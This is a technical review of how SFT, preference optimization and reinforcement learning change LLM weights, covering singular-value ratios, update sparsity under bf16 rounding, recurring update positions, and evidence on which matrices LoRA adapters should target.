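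The study used four base models, each with an instruction-tuned version and a "reasoning" version trained with SFT on long worked solutions written by a larger model. The table shows the mean ratio over all layers for the largest 90% of singular values.

| Base model | Version | Query, key, value, gate, up, down | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Instruct | 0.902–0.908 | 0.904 |
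| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reasoning | 0.951–0.972 | 1.355 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruct | 0.902–0.910 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reasoning | 0.974–0.985 | 1.380 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct | 0.995–0.996 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 0.990–1.004 | 1.411 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reasoning | 0.986–0.994 | 1.395 |

Within a model, nearly every matrix in every layer has about the same ratio. The standard deviations are mostly below 0.01, but they reach 0.019 in the Llama reasoning model, above the 1% limit He and Cao give. For comparison, they took two models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and divided the singular values of Qwen2.5-1.5B by those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The mean ratios ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, with standard deviations as high as 0.17.

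Only the attention output matrix departs from the pattern, and only in the reasoning models, where its singular values grew by 36 to 41%. The norm of a difference is never smaller than the difference of the norms, so multiplying all singular values by a factor α implies a relative change of at least |α − 1|. This lower bound is more than a third for the output matrices, compared with 0.2 to 0.5% for the matrices in Llama-3.1-8B's Instruct version. He and Cao argue that the larger output matrices concentrate probability on a few tokens, which makes the model less likely to end its answer and so lengthens its reasoning. However, such a large and nearly uniform increase would be a strange result of ordinary fine-tuning. The checkpoints are public, so readers can compare the norms of the output matrices directly before relying on this finding.

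The ratios close to 1 in the Llama and Qwen2.5-14B Instruct results mostly confirm that the deltas were small, since a small delta can't move any singular value far. The 10% shrinkage in the Qwen2.5-Math Instruct models needs an explanation, and weight decay is probably at most part of it. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step, so it would shrink all matrices equally. But with a typical decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-5, it would take about 105,000 steps to remove 10%.

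He and Cao's other finding is that the directions on the two sides of a matrix rotate together. With Q for the shared rotation, they approximate the trained matrix as

W(after) ≈ (UQ) (αΣ) (VQ)ᵀ

They tested the singular values and the rotations separately on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. When they replaced the model's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a constant, its score on the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K barely changed (85.1% to 85.6%), but its score on the harder MATH-500 fell from 65.5% to 61.7%. When they undid the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices, both scores fell to zero. Replacing that side's rotation with the other side's brought GSM8K back to 84.5%.

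Pairing the trained model's input directions with the base model's output directions scrambles the matrix regardless of what the training taught. The collapse to zero therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the rotation encodes what post-training taught the model.

A shared rotation may not be specific to post-training either. Take a small change E to a square matrix, and let m_ij be its component linking output direction i to input direction j. To first order, the two sides rotate between directions i and j by an average of

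(m_ij + m_ji) / 2(σ_j − σ_i)

and their rotations differ by only

(m_ij − m_ji) / (σ_i + σ_j)

Large weight matrices have many nearly equal singular values. If two of them are 2.00 and 1.99, and the weight change has entries m_ij = 0.002 and m_ji = 0 in the basis of singular vectors, the corresponding left and right singular vectors both rotate by about 5.7 degrees, and the two rotations differ by about 0.03 degrees. Random noise would also produce nearly equal rotations. Comparison with another base model can't rule this out, because two base models differ by far more than a small change. A better control would add random noise with the same norm as the actual weight change.

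Even so, the scaling result counts against one version of the idea that SFT is concentrated, in which training rebuilds the singular values of a few layers and leaves the others as they were. Some layers may still have moved farther than others, because a rotation changes the weights without changing the singular values. For example, if a matrix has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, rotating both sides by 1 degree produces a relative change of 1.6%, and rotating them by 5 degrees produces a change of 7.8%. The singular values are 3 and 1 in both cases. Two layers could therefore look identical in He and Cao's table and differ fivefold in the measurements of Harada et al. or Zhao et al.

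### Directions of change in reading and writing matrices

Ruscio and Thompson measured the direction of the deltas and ignored their size. For the query and key matrices, which read from the residual stream, they used the ratio described earlier, in which 1 means that a delta favours the 50 strongest directions of the layer's input no more than a random delta would. For the attention output and MLP down matrices, which write to the stream, they also used the 50 directions to which the unembedding responds most strongly. A delta along these prediction directions would most directly affect the next-token scores.

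| Delta from base to SFT or Instruct model | Query and key, input directions | Output and down, prediction directions | Output and down, input directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.14 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu 3) | 2.17 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.71 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.59 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.76 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
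| Mistral-7B | 2.59 | 1.13 | 1.26 |

The Tulu and OLMo rows show the effect of SFT alone, while the Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B rows use Meta's Instruct models. Over all 14 comparisons, which also include models trained with preference optimization, the averages were 2.08, 1.10 and 1.28. For the value, gate and up matrices, the average along the input directions was 1.36.

Doubling every entry of a delta leaves its ratio unchanged, so these numbers do not show that query and key matrices changed twice as much as the others. The concentration in certain directions is also mild in absolute terms. Fifty directions out of 4,096 are 1.2% of the total, so a ratio of 2 means they hold 2.4% of the squared norm.

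The pattern in the reading matrices comes from the activations, because a layer's inputs vary much more along some directions than others. In SFT runs on Pythia-410M, a small open model, the ratio for the raw query and key gradients was 7.6. Pairing each error signal with a different token's input left the ratio about the same, at 7.9, so the inputs alone were enough to produce it. Adam then cut the ratio to 3.1 by rescaling each weight's step. A different optimizer might produce a different pattern from the same data.

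The writing matrices receive a structured error signal during SFT. In OLMo-2-1B, 50 of 2,048 directions held 55 to 59% of the signal's variance. The overlap between those directions and the prediction directions was 0.026 to 0.029, close to the 0.024 expected by chance.

### Timing rather than objective

Ruscio and Thompson claim that alignment is distinctive in weight space because of when it happens, not what it optimizes. Their evidence comes mainly from Pythia-410M, which has public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The writing matrices line up with the prediction directions early in pretraining. The ratio, computed here for the weights themselves, rises from 1.00 at step 16 to 2.52 at step 1,000, then falls to 1.30 by the final step, 143,000. On this account, any training after the early peak should leave the same pattern in its deltas as alignment does.

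Late in pretraining, between steps 128,000 and 143,000, the changes to the query and key matrices had an average ratio of 3.30 along the input directions, though most of this came from the query matrices (5.04, against 1.57 for the key matrices). Ruscio and Thompson then continued training from a common starting point for 128 steps with each of three objectives. The ratio was 6.91 for ordinary text prediction, 3.52 for SFT and 3.74 for DPO. The writing matrices had a ratio of 1.42 along the prediction directions under all three objectives.

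The text-prediction figure may be too high, because that run trained on the same corpus that defined the input directions. The DPO run is weak evidence about alignment, since the model ranked the preferred responses better than before on only about half of the test pairs. E5-Mistral-7B, a Mistral model later trained to produce text embeddings, is a counterexample to a strict reading of the claim. Its ratio along the prediction directions is 1.71, well above the highest value of 1.21 among the aligned models, so a late objective can leave a different pattern. It is safer to conclude that the read-write asymmetry is not specific to alignment, because ordinary pretraining produces it too.

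### Uneven in size, direction or usefulness

The three studies are compatible because each measures something different. Harada and colleagues measured the size of the changes and found the largest in late layers. He and Cao found uniform ratios, with one large exception in the output matrices of reasoning models, but these ratios don't capture rotation, so they don't contradict Harada and colleagues' result. Ruscio and Thompson measured the direction of the changes and found it furthest from random in the query and key matrices.

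The least settled question is whether changes to some layers and modules are more useful than changes to others. The correlation at 0.6 of the depth suggests that they are, but without an intervention it can't show which layers produce the gain. Ruscio and Thompson tested module types by training LoRA adapters on one group of matrices at a time, with the same number of parameters. Adapters on all groups together lowered the loss on held-out SFT data by 0.248. Adapters on the value, gate and up matrices alone lowered it by 0.250, and those on the output and down matrices by 0.244. Adapters on the query and key matrices, whose deltas have the most distinctive directions, lowered it least, by 0.205. These results come from two seeds and measure loss, not behaviour, but they give no reason to place adapters where the directional pattern is strongest.

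## Where preference optimization and reinforcement learning change the weights

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning usually leave most stored weights exactly as they were, whereas SFT changes nearly all of them. The weights that preference optimization and reinforcement learning do change are scattered across all the layers. Researchers broadly agree on this pattern but dispute its cause, and the cause determines how much a map of the changed weights can reveal about training.

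### Unchanged weights in public checkpoints

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models with the checkpoints those models were trained from, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by at most 1e-5. They group DPO and related methods with reinforcement learning, although DPO doesn't generate new responses during training.

| Algorithm | Learns from | Released model | Unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
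| DPO | Response pairs | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 81.4% |
| DPO | Response pairs | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-DPO | 95.2% |
| SimPO | Response pairs, no reference model | Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO | 86.5% |
| ORPO | Response pairs, no reference model | mistral-orpo-beta | 76.9% |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Eurus-7b-kto | 96.0% |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Llama-3-Base-8B-SFT-KTO | 81.2% |
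| PPO | The model's own attempts | math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | 80.8% |
| PRIME | The model's own attempts, with rewards for steps | Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 77.0% |
| GRPO | The model's own attempts | deepseek-math-7b-rl | 68.5% |
| GRPO | The model's own attempts | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |

In the SFT stages of three models, by contrast, only 6% to 15% of the weights stayed the same. The range of 68.5% to 96.0% for the other algorithms omits a second ORPO model, mistral-orpo-alpha, which an appendix to the same paper lists at 53.2%. The appendix also gives 76.4% for the SimPO model, while the table gives 86.5%.

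Mukherjee and colleagues also looked at where the weights changed, which is more relevant to adapter placement. They plotted the share of unchanged weights for every layer and matrix type in one DPO model and one PRIME model. The share was similar across most layers and matrices, so the changes weren't confined to late layers or to attention. With similar shares, most of the changed weights would still be in the MLP because it is larger.

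The exception was layer normalization, whose learned scale factors hardly changed. Rounding may explain this, because normalization weights are usually much larger than the entries of a weight matrix, and the gap between adjacent bf16 values grows with their size. At a learning rate of 5e-7, which Mukherjee and colleagues used in their own DPO and PRIME runs, it takes about 120 steps in the same direction to change the stored value of a matrix weight of 0.02, and about 3,900 to change that of a normalization weight of 0.6.

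They also found that the updates had nearly full rank, at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. This is only weak evidence against using low-rank adapters for RL, because a matrix with randomly scattered non-zero entries almost always has full rank. Rounding can scatter the changes in this way even if the underlying update has low rank.

### Training only the changed weights

If training leaves most weights unchanged, it should work about as well with those weights frozen. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by recording which weights changed in a full run, then repeating the training from the same starting checkpoint with all other weights frozen. With the weights frozen, DPO averaged 41.9 on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 for the full run, and PRIME scored 72.2 on MATH-500, compared with 69.8.

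The restricted and full models also had similar weights. At the usual tolerance of 1e-5, 94.0% of weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and at 1e-4 all matched. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the two procedures produce nearly identical models.

That overstates the agreement, because frozen weights match automatically. If the DPO run trained 18.6% of the weights, the share that changed in the released Tulu model, then the 6% that didn't match are about a third of the trained weights. The same calculation gives about two fifths for PRIME. The tolerance of 1e-4 is also 200 times the learning rate, so many weights may not have moved that far in either run.

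The test scores are better evidence, but they don't show that the selected weights were special. That would require a comparison with equally many random weights. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, made such a comparison, and selected their weights before training rather than after it. They ranked the weights by diagonal Fisher information:

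F_i = E[ (∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θ_i)² ]

Here θ_i is one weight, x is a prompt and y is a response the model generates. F_i is large if a small change to θ_i strongly affects the probabilities of these responses.

The model was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which scored 22.65% on MATH-500 before training. Reinforcement learning on only the top 0.1% of weights by this ranking achieved 85% of the improvement from training all of them, and the top 5% achieved 99%. Random selections of the same size did substantially worse. Training a small set of well-chosen weights can therefore produce most of the improvement on this task, though Zhang and colleagues note that such a set needn't be unique.

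### Training data close to the model's own outputs

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. They argue that a model's weights need little change if it already assigns high probability to the responses it trains on. Reinforcement learning meets this condition because the model generates the responses. DPO can meet it if an earlier SFT stage trained the model on the same data.

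They support this with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, which uses the SFT loss but left 91.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights unchanged. An iterative version left 69.4% unchanged. DPO on data far from the model's outputs left only about 7% unchanged in Zephyr-7B, compared with 81.4% for the Tulu model, which had gone through SFT first.

They also ruled out two other explanations for the unchanged weights. Some algorithms penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, and many limit the size of each gradient. A GRPO run with both restraints left 69.8% of the weights unchanged, and a run without them left 68.8%.

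Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why the data might matter. They show that the expected gradient g_i of a weight satisfies

|g_i| ≤ √E[a²] · √F_i

where a depends on the training method. For reinforcement learning, a is the reward minus its average for the prompt. For SFT, it is the response's probability in the training data divided by its probability under the model, minus 1. Take a problem that the model solves in a quarter of its attempts, with rewards of 1 and 0. The first factor is then √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. If SFT instead trains on a single written solution to which the model assigns a probability of 0.001, the factor is √(1/0.001 − 1), or about 32.

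The bound on the gradient is then about 73 times as high for SFT. But Adam largely removes differences in gradient size, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover the change accumulated over a training run. So the bound alone doesn't explain why fewer weights change.

The comparisons between checkpoints are also weaker than they look, because the models differ in more than their data. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that RL typically uses lower learning rates than SFT because higher ones make it unstable. Their own GRPO runs became unstable above about 5e-6.

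Some models don't fit the explanation. mistral-orpo-beta was trained with ORPO, without an earlier SFT stage and on responses it hadn't generated, yet 76.9% of its weights stayed the same. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists an SFT model, MiniMath, with 60.4% of its weights unchanged, compared with 46.5% for one RL model. Training on data close to the model's own outputs is probably one cause among several. A cleaner test would fine-tune one model once on its own answers and, separately, once on answers from another source, with the same learning rate and number of steps.

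The share of weights left unchanged also depends on the number of training steps. Mukherjee and colleagues tracked the PRIME run through 21 checkpoints and found that this share fell before levelling off at around 80%. In their own DPO runs from the Tulu SFT model, only 63.3% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 81.4% in the released model. They used small batches, which give more optimizer steps per pass over the data and may explain some of the gap.

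### Rounding and the learning rate

Zhu and colleagues dispute that the unchanged weights received no training signal. Using their bf16-aware test, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged in twelve RL checkpoints, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in three SFT checkpoints. RL still changed a smaller share of stored weights than SFT, but the lower end of the RL range for unchanged weights fell substantially.

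Two of these checkpoints also appear in the study by Wu and colleagues, who used the fixed tolerance of 1e-5. The same files therefore have two measurements:

| Checkpoint | Unchanged, bf16-aware test | Unchanged, fixed 1e-5 tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | 45.5% | 70.3% |

In both models, the fixed tolerance hid changes to about a quarter of all the weights.

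The remaining sparsity depends heavily on the learning rate. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more updates were large enough to register in bf16, most of the sparsity disappeared, though they give no figures. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that sparsity mostly vanishes in float32, with no gain in task performance. Miahi and Belilovsky calculated that the sizes of the weights alone would keep 95% to 98% of single-step changes from registering in bf16 at ordinary RL learning rates.

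Preference training shows the same dependence. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines DPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with updates applied directly to bf16 weights, without a float32 copy. The fraction of the update that survives rounding grows with the learning rate. The paper conjectures that learning rates high enough for nearly the whole update to survive are already too high for good post-training. If so, sparsity partly reflects the low learning rates that preference training needs.

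Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding is the whole explanation, because small updates can accumulate in the float32 master copy. They conclude that training must consistently change some parts of the model more than others.

But the updates to a weight could also mostly cancel out. If every step moved each weight by 1e-6 in a random direction, the typical distance after 3,000 steps would be about 5.5e-5 (1e-6 × √3,000). That is usually enough to change the stored value of a weight of 0.005, borderline for 0.02 and usually too little for 0.05. Many weights would therefore stay the same even though training updated them all in the same way. Real updates aren't random, so this doesn't refute Zhu and colleagues, but sparsity alone isn't evidence that training favors certain weights.

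### Positions that recur across runs

Better evidence for such a preference comes from the five runs that Zhu and colleagues compared. As described earlier, 58% of the query-matrix weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, a share known as the Jaccard overlap. If two runs change shares p and q of the weights independently, the expected overlap is

J = pq / (p + q − pq)

If each run changes 60% of the weights, the overlap expected by chance is 0.36 / 0.84, or 0.43. The observed overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60% by chance. The other matrices in the layer had similar overlaps, of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. These figures come from one layer of one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

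The differences in weight size mentioned earlier could by themselves account for an overlap this large. If half the weights are small and have a 90% chance of changing in any run, and the other half are large and have a 30% chance, each run still changes 60% of the weights. The share that changes in both runs is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.45, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. This is slightly more than the overlap between Zhu and colleagues' runs, even though the two runs in this example share only their starting weights.

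Wu and colleagues compared two RL models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in which 14.3% and 23.3% of the weights changed. The same 11.5% of weights changed in both, compared with 3.3% if the overlap were random. About half of these shared changes (5.6% of all weights) were in opposite directions, so the runs agreed on direction no more often than expected by chance. This is also what one would expect if weight size determines which changes are visible and the training data determine their direction.

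The DeepScaleR and DeepCoder runs agree more closely. They changed 18.5% of the weights in common and moved only 1.9% of all weights in opposite directions, so about nine in ten of the shared changes were in the same direction. Wu and colleagues describe RL updates as nearly orthogonal, but they measured the angle for only two pairs of models, which didn't include this one.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the overlap also persists across algorithms. They compared a DPO model and a PRIME model trained from the same SFT checkpoint on different data. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59.1% also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

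The changed weights also form stripes within matrices. Zhu and colleagues mapped how many of five runs changed each weight and found horizontal stripes in the query, key and value matrices and vertical stripes in the output matrix. These rows and columns correspond to individual channels inside attention heads. The pattern along the residual-stream side of the query and output matrices was much weaker. The stripes appeared early and stayed in the same positions from step 240 to step 1,200 as the number of changed weights grew. Llama and Mistral models had similar stripes.

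Independent random changes to equally sized weights wouldn't produce stripes. A channel could stand out because its weights are small or because its gradients keep pointing in the same direction, and plotting the original weight sizes next to the stripes would help distinguish the two.

### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues combine these observations into a theory with three "gates".

1. Each RL step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. The model learns from its own responses, and algorithms such as GRPO limit how far a response's probability can move in one step.
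2. The structure of the pretrained weights steers this small step away from directions where the model is most sensitive.
3. bf16 rounding hides the smallest changes, which makes the result look sparse.

For the first gate, they measure the change in output probabilities by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If one step changes it by at most K, then to a good approximation

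‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ is the lowest sensitivity along any direction the update can use. In a run without an explicit KL penalty, the divergence from the original model rose steadily rather than jumping. This is modest support, since the bound covers one step and a run has thousands. The derivation also assumes that the model trains on its own responses, which leaves out DPO.

The third gate has the most support, which comes from the learning-rate and float32 results. The second gate is the distinctive part of the theory, and Zhu and colleagues tested it in several ways.

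They first compared how far training rotated the strongest singular directions of each matrix. RL rotated them much less than SFT in three Qwen-based models and hardly changed the singular values. However, any sufficiently small change has this effect, as their own bound makes clear. If γ is the gap between the k-th singular value and the next one, then the angle θ by which the top k directions rotate satisfies

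sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / γ

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the delta. A control with SFT or random noise of the same size would show whether RL does anything special.

Zhu and colleagues next tested "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of a matrix. They use these as a stand-in for the most sensitive weights, because measuring sensitivity directly takes too much computation. RL changed principal weights less often than chance and small weights more often. When the researchers removed small weights from the principal group, the overlap between principal and changed weights fell further. This fits their theory, but rounding alone would also produce it, because the remaining weights are large and change less readily in bf16.

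They then altered the pretrained weights of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's outputs. They rotated the value and output matrices in both layers and reordered the attention heads in one. After RL, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere, so the recurring positions must depend on how each matrix stores its weights. But this doesn't establish that sensitivity is the reason. Rotation mixes large and small weights, which erases the size differences that affect rounding, and reordering moves a head's weights to new positions even if training changes them in the same way as before.

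Finally, they trained only selected weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and averaged the scores on four mathematics tests:

| Weights trained | Share of matrix weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
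| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst results, as the theory predicts, but most of the gaps are only one or two points. Training only the small weights did almost as well as training all of them. Rounding could contribute here too, because the model computes with bf16 weights, and many small updates to large weights don't change their bf16 values.

The theory also implies that PiSSA, a LoRA variant that initializes its adapters from a matrix's strongest singular directions, shouldn't beat ordinary LoRA in RL. It didn't at ranks 8, 32 or 64, and it often collapsed at higher learning rates. The initialization could also have caused the collapse in another way. Both of PiSSA's adapter factors start far from zero, so the same learning rate can change their product more than in LoRA, where one factor starts at zero.

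Together, the tests are good evidence that the pretrained weights influence which stored values RL changes, but they don't yet separate the effect of the model's sensitivity from that of weight size.

### How even the spread is

The even spread across layers doesn't depend on settling that question. In 7B models, Wu and colleagues found that RLVR changed the layers between the token embedding and the output head (the unembedding) nearly evenly. SFT changes were also concentrated in those layers. The main difference was that SFT substantially changed the output head, while RLVR rarely did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to SFT's training on fixed target tokens, though its higher learning rates could contribute.

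The overlap figures from Zhu and colleagues imply a similarly even spread across module types. If each of the five runs changed roughly the same share of each matrix as the others, the overlap expected by chance in layer 13 corresponds to about 54% of weights changed in the output matrix, 64% in the value matrix, and intermediate shares in the other five matrices.

*PRISM* (2026) reports a less even distribution of changes. It counts only weights that changed by more than 1%, which excludes those that moved by a single bf16 step. Under RL, the value and output matrices had the largest shares of weights above this threshold, at 5.7% and 5.6% in Granite-3.3 and 8.5% and 7.2% in Nemotron-H. The distribution was almost the same with or without an extra training stage before RL.

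The changes can also vary in size even when their number stays the same. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the relative change in each matrix differed by layer, module type, task and model, across several models trained on science questions, mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B changed broadly and strongly on GSM8K, while the changes in DeepSeek-LLM-7B were more moderate.

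These results are compatible with a flat sparsity profile. If 20% of the weights change in each of two equally large layers, by 1e-5 in one and 1e-4 in the other, the layers have the same sparsity, but the norms of their changes differ tenfold. Preference optimization and RL do change stored weights in every layer and every type of matrix, in similar proportions, and the changes follow a recurring pattern within matrices. Sparsity maps therefore give no reason to exclude whole layers, but they don't show that every layer changes by the same amount or matters equally for behaviour.

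### Preference and safety training

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. All twelve RL checkpoints in the main comparison by Zhu and colleagues were trained with verifiable rewards, most of them only on mathematics or code. They also examined two Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO and SimPO to follow instructions. The singular values and directions of those models' weights changed as little as those of the other RL models.

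Six of the ten models in the table from Mukherjee and colleagues had preference training. But the researchers published layer-by-layer results for only one of those six, and they evaluated their restricted DPO run on reasoning tests. None of these studies traced a change in refusals, honesty or tone to particular layers or matrices.

Rounding a checkpoint is likely to hide more of the weight changes from preference training than from other kinds of training, because preference training often uses very low learning rates. A developer who wants to know where training on refusals changed a model should save the float32 weights from the run.

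## Choosing which module types to adapt

Maps of changed weights give no reason to leave out a whole module type, but they can't show which types are worth adapting. Researchers test that by training adapters on different sets of matrices and comparing the results. The usual sets are attention-only, MLP-only and all-linear, which covers every attention and MLP matrix.

At the same rank, the three setups have different numbers of parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, MLP-only adapters have about 2.1 times as many as attention-only adapters, and all-linear adapters have about 3.1 times as many as attention-only adapters. If all-linear performs better at equal rank, the extra parameters could be the reason. A fairer test gives the smaller setup a higher rank so that the parameter counts match.

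### From query and value matrices to all-linear

Hu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3, holding the number of adapter parameters at about 18 million. That is enough for rank 8 on one type of attention matrix in all 96 layers, rank 4 on two types, or rank 2 on all four. They measured accuracy at writing database queries (WikiSQL) and at judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI). The row below for query matrices alone comes from their separate test of ranks, which includes the same setup.

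| Matrices adapted | Rank | WikiSQL | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query | 8 | 70.4 | 90.7 |
| Query, key | 4 | 71.4 | 91.3 |
| Query, value | 4 | 73.7 | 91.3 |
| Query, key, value, output | 2 | 73.7 | 91.7 |

Hu and colleagues named query and value as the best combination to adapt and used that pair in most of their experiments. In their results, however, adapting all four attention matrices did equally well on WikiSQL and slightly better on MultiNLI. Scores varied between random seeds by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI.

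The rank test in "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" is even stronger evidence for adapting more matrices. Rank 1 on all four attention matrices scored 74.1 on WikiSQL, while rank 64 on the query matrix alone scored 70.0 with 16 times as many parameters. But the paper kept the MLP frozen throughout and left adapting it to future work. A test would have fit the parameter budget, since rank 1 on both MLP matrices in every layer of GPT-3 adds about 11.8 million parameters. The default of adapting the query and value matrices therefore came from a comparison that excluded the MLP, which holds most of the model's weights.

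*AILoRA* (2025) describes a similar fixed-budget test on RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model, again with the MLP frozen. Adapting more than one type of attention matrix generally worked better than adapting one, and adapting only the key matrix was nearly the worst choice. Adapting query and value together scored highest, but only that pair used the paper's own initialization method, so the result doesn't show that the pair itself is best.

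In *QLoRA*, published two years after LoRA, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) made the case for adapting the MLP as well. They trained adapters on top of a frozen model compressed to 4 bits per weight. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca instruction set, adapters on only the query and value matrices fell short of full fine-tuning, but adapters on all the linear matrices in each layer, including those in the MLP, matched it. The number of adapters mattered most, and the rank made no difference.

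All-linear adapters have more parameters, but that alone doesn't explain this result well, because raising the rank also adds parameters and didn't help. Dettmers and colleagues also pointed out that extra adapters use little memory. In their 7B example, the adapter weights took up 26 MB and the compressed base model 5,048 MB.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) used much larger datasets of code and mathematics. They wrote that adapting all module types had by then become best practice, and their tests on Llama-2-7B supported it. Attention-only adapters did worst, and the MLP matrices accounted for most of the gain.

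*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still follows the older default, listing the four attention matrices as the typical targets and the MLP matrices as an addition for full coverage.

### Attention-only and MLP-only at equal size

Thinking Machines Lab made the most careful comparison in 2025. Its SFT experiments trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, mainly on Tulu 3, for instruction following, and OpenThoughts3, for reasoning. The researchers measured loss instead of benchmark scores because loss is less noisy and less tied to a particular task.

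They also tried a range of learning rates for every setup and compared each setup's best result. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so if all setups had shared one rate, a setup could have done worse simply because the rate didn't suit it.

On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters at rank 128, although the two had about the same number of parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters did not improve performance.

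An adapter on the unembedding would explain why the published parameter count for all-linear adapters is slightly higher than adapters on the attention and MLP matrices alone would give. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, such an adapter adds about 132,000 parameters per unit of rank. The counts for the other setups are also consistent with this explanation.

| Setup | Published | Without unembedding adapter | With unembedding adapter |
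| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, rank 256 | 0.25B | 218M | 252M |
| MLP, rank 128 | 0.24B | 226M | 243M |
| MLP, rank 256 | 0.49B | 453M | 487M |
| All, rank 256 | 0.70B | 671M | 705M |

The parameter counts are consistent with an adapter on either the unembedding or the input embedding, since both would add the same number of parameters. The unembedding is more likely because *tinker.types.LoraConfig*, which lists the settings for Thinking Machines Lab's training service, has a separate switch for it, alongside those for attention and MLP.

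The comparison holds with or without an unembedding adapter. Attention-only had about 4% fewer parameters than MLP-only if there was no such adapter, and about 4% more if there was. If there was one, as inferred, "attention-only" meant attention plus unembedding, and even that combination did worse than MLP-only.

Thinking Machines Lab found the same order in two other settings, SFT on a small part of OpenThoughts3 with all adapters at rank 256 and reinforcement learning on MATH. It doesn't report matching the parameter counts in either setting. This matters less for the RL runs, where attention-only adapters fell behind despite having enough capacity. Even at rank 1, they have about 850,000 parameters, while a full MATH run provides an estimated 320,000 bits of information.

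The result also held for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model, but parameter count could explain more of it there. Each expert got its own adapter, at an eighth of the nominal rank because eight experts process each token. The model's dimensions imply that the expert adapters have nearly eight times as many parameters as attention adapters of the same nominal rank.

### The kernel argument

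Why would attention adapters learn more slowly even when they have enough parameters? Thinking Machines Lab offers a possible explanation based on how a training step on one token affects the model's predictions for others. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log probability of token i with respect to the weights, and define

K(i, j) = gᵢ · gⱼ

A small step of size η that makes token j more likely moves the weights by ηgⱼ. The log probability of token i then changes by about ηK(i, j). The table of K(i, j) for all pairs of tokens is the empirical neural tangent kernel. While the gradients stay roughly constant, as they do early in fine-tuning, the kernel determines what the model learns from each example.

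The dot product is a sum over all weights, so the kernel splits into a part from attention and a part from the MLP:

K(i, j) = K_attention(i, j) + K_MLP(i, j)

If every weight contributed equally to the kernel, attention would supply about 19% of it in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and the MLP about 81%. Freezing a matrix removes its contribution, so MLP-only adapters would keep much more of the kernel than attention-only adapters.

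The argument also requires that an adapter behave like the full matrix it is attached to. Because B starts at zero, only B receives a gradient at first. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the gradient for B is

(α/r) G Aᵀ

Since A is random, the dot product of two adapter gradients is, on average, proportional to the dot product of the full gradients. Each adapter's contribution to the kernel is therefore a scaled and somewhat noisy copy of the contribution from the matrix it adapts. Thinking Machines Lab cites Malladi and colleagues, who found that LoRA on all layers has approximately the same kernel as full fine-tuning.

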